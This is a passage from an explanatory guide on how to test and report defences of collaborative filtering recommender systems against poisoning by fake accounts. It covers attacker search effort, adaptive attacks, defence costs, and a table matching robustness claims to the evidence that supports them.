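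Testers should describe the attacker's search effort separately. For Anelli and colleagues' attacks, that would be the number and length of the steps. For others, it might be computing time, queries or retraining rounds. Testers should also show whether damage was still rising when the search ended. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) found that the effects of nearly all the attacks and defences it studied grew at first and then settled, so an early measurement could mislead. It advises against summing up robustness in a single success rate.

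For each attack, the tester should say whether the attacker planned it on an undefended copy or against the finished defence, as in the GCoAttack tests. The tester should also report when an attack couldn't be adapted, as Zhang and colleagues did for one of theirs.

The tester should also report any drawbacks the defence has when nobody is attacking. The usual measure, accuracy on clean data, would not reflect APR's narrower range of recommendations or the extra time that RVD takes. On Yelp, with matrix factorisation, RVD increased the time needed to serve one user from 0.007 to 0.056 seconds.

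### Which test supports which claim

These details let a reader check whether the evidence for a defence supports its designers' claim. The easiest claim to get wrong is that one defence is better than another, because it is incomplete until the designers say which attackers they mean. On MovieLens-1M, for example, RVD is better than RMF for an operator who expects all seven attacks equally often, but worse for one who wants to limit the greatest damage found. Claims about current fraud need evidence from real fraudsters, who may not behave like any attack in the research literature.

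| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "No attacker can do more than this much damage" | A proof covering every attack within a stated capability, as in certified robustness | Any number of failed attacks, even with full knowledge |
| "Better than defence B" | Tests of both defences with the same data, capability and search effort, using attacks adapted to each, and a statement of which attackers the comparison covers | Scores from separate papers, or one set of fake accounts planned without either defence |
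| "Stops current fraud" | A trial on the working site or on recent real fraud, with the site's usual account checks and an estimate of the fraud that went undetected | Success against published attacks in a simulation |
| "Expected loss is low" | Damage from each plausible kind of attacker, a range of probabilities for each, and the cost in accuracy when there is no attack | A worst-case figure alone, or a plain average over the attacks that the testers happened to run |
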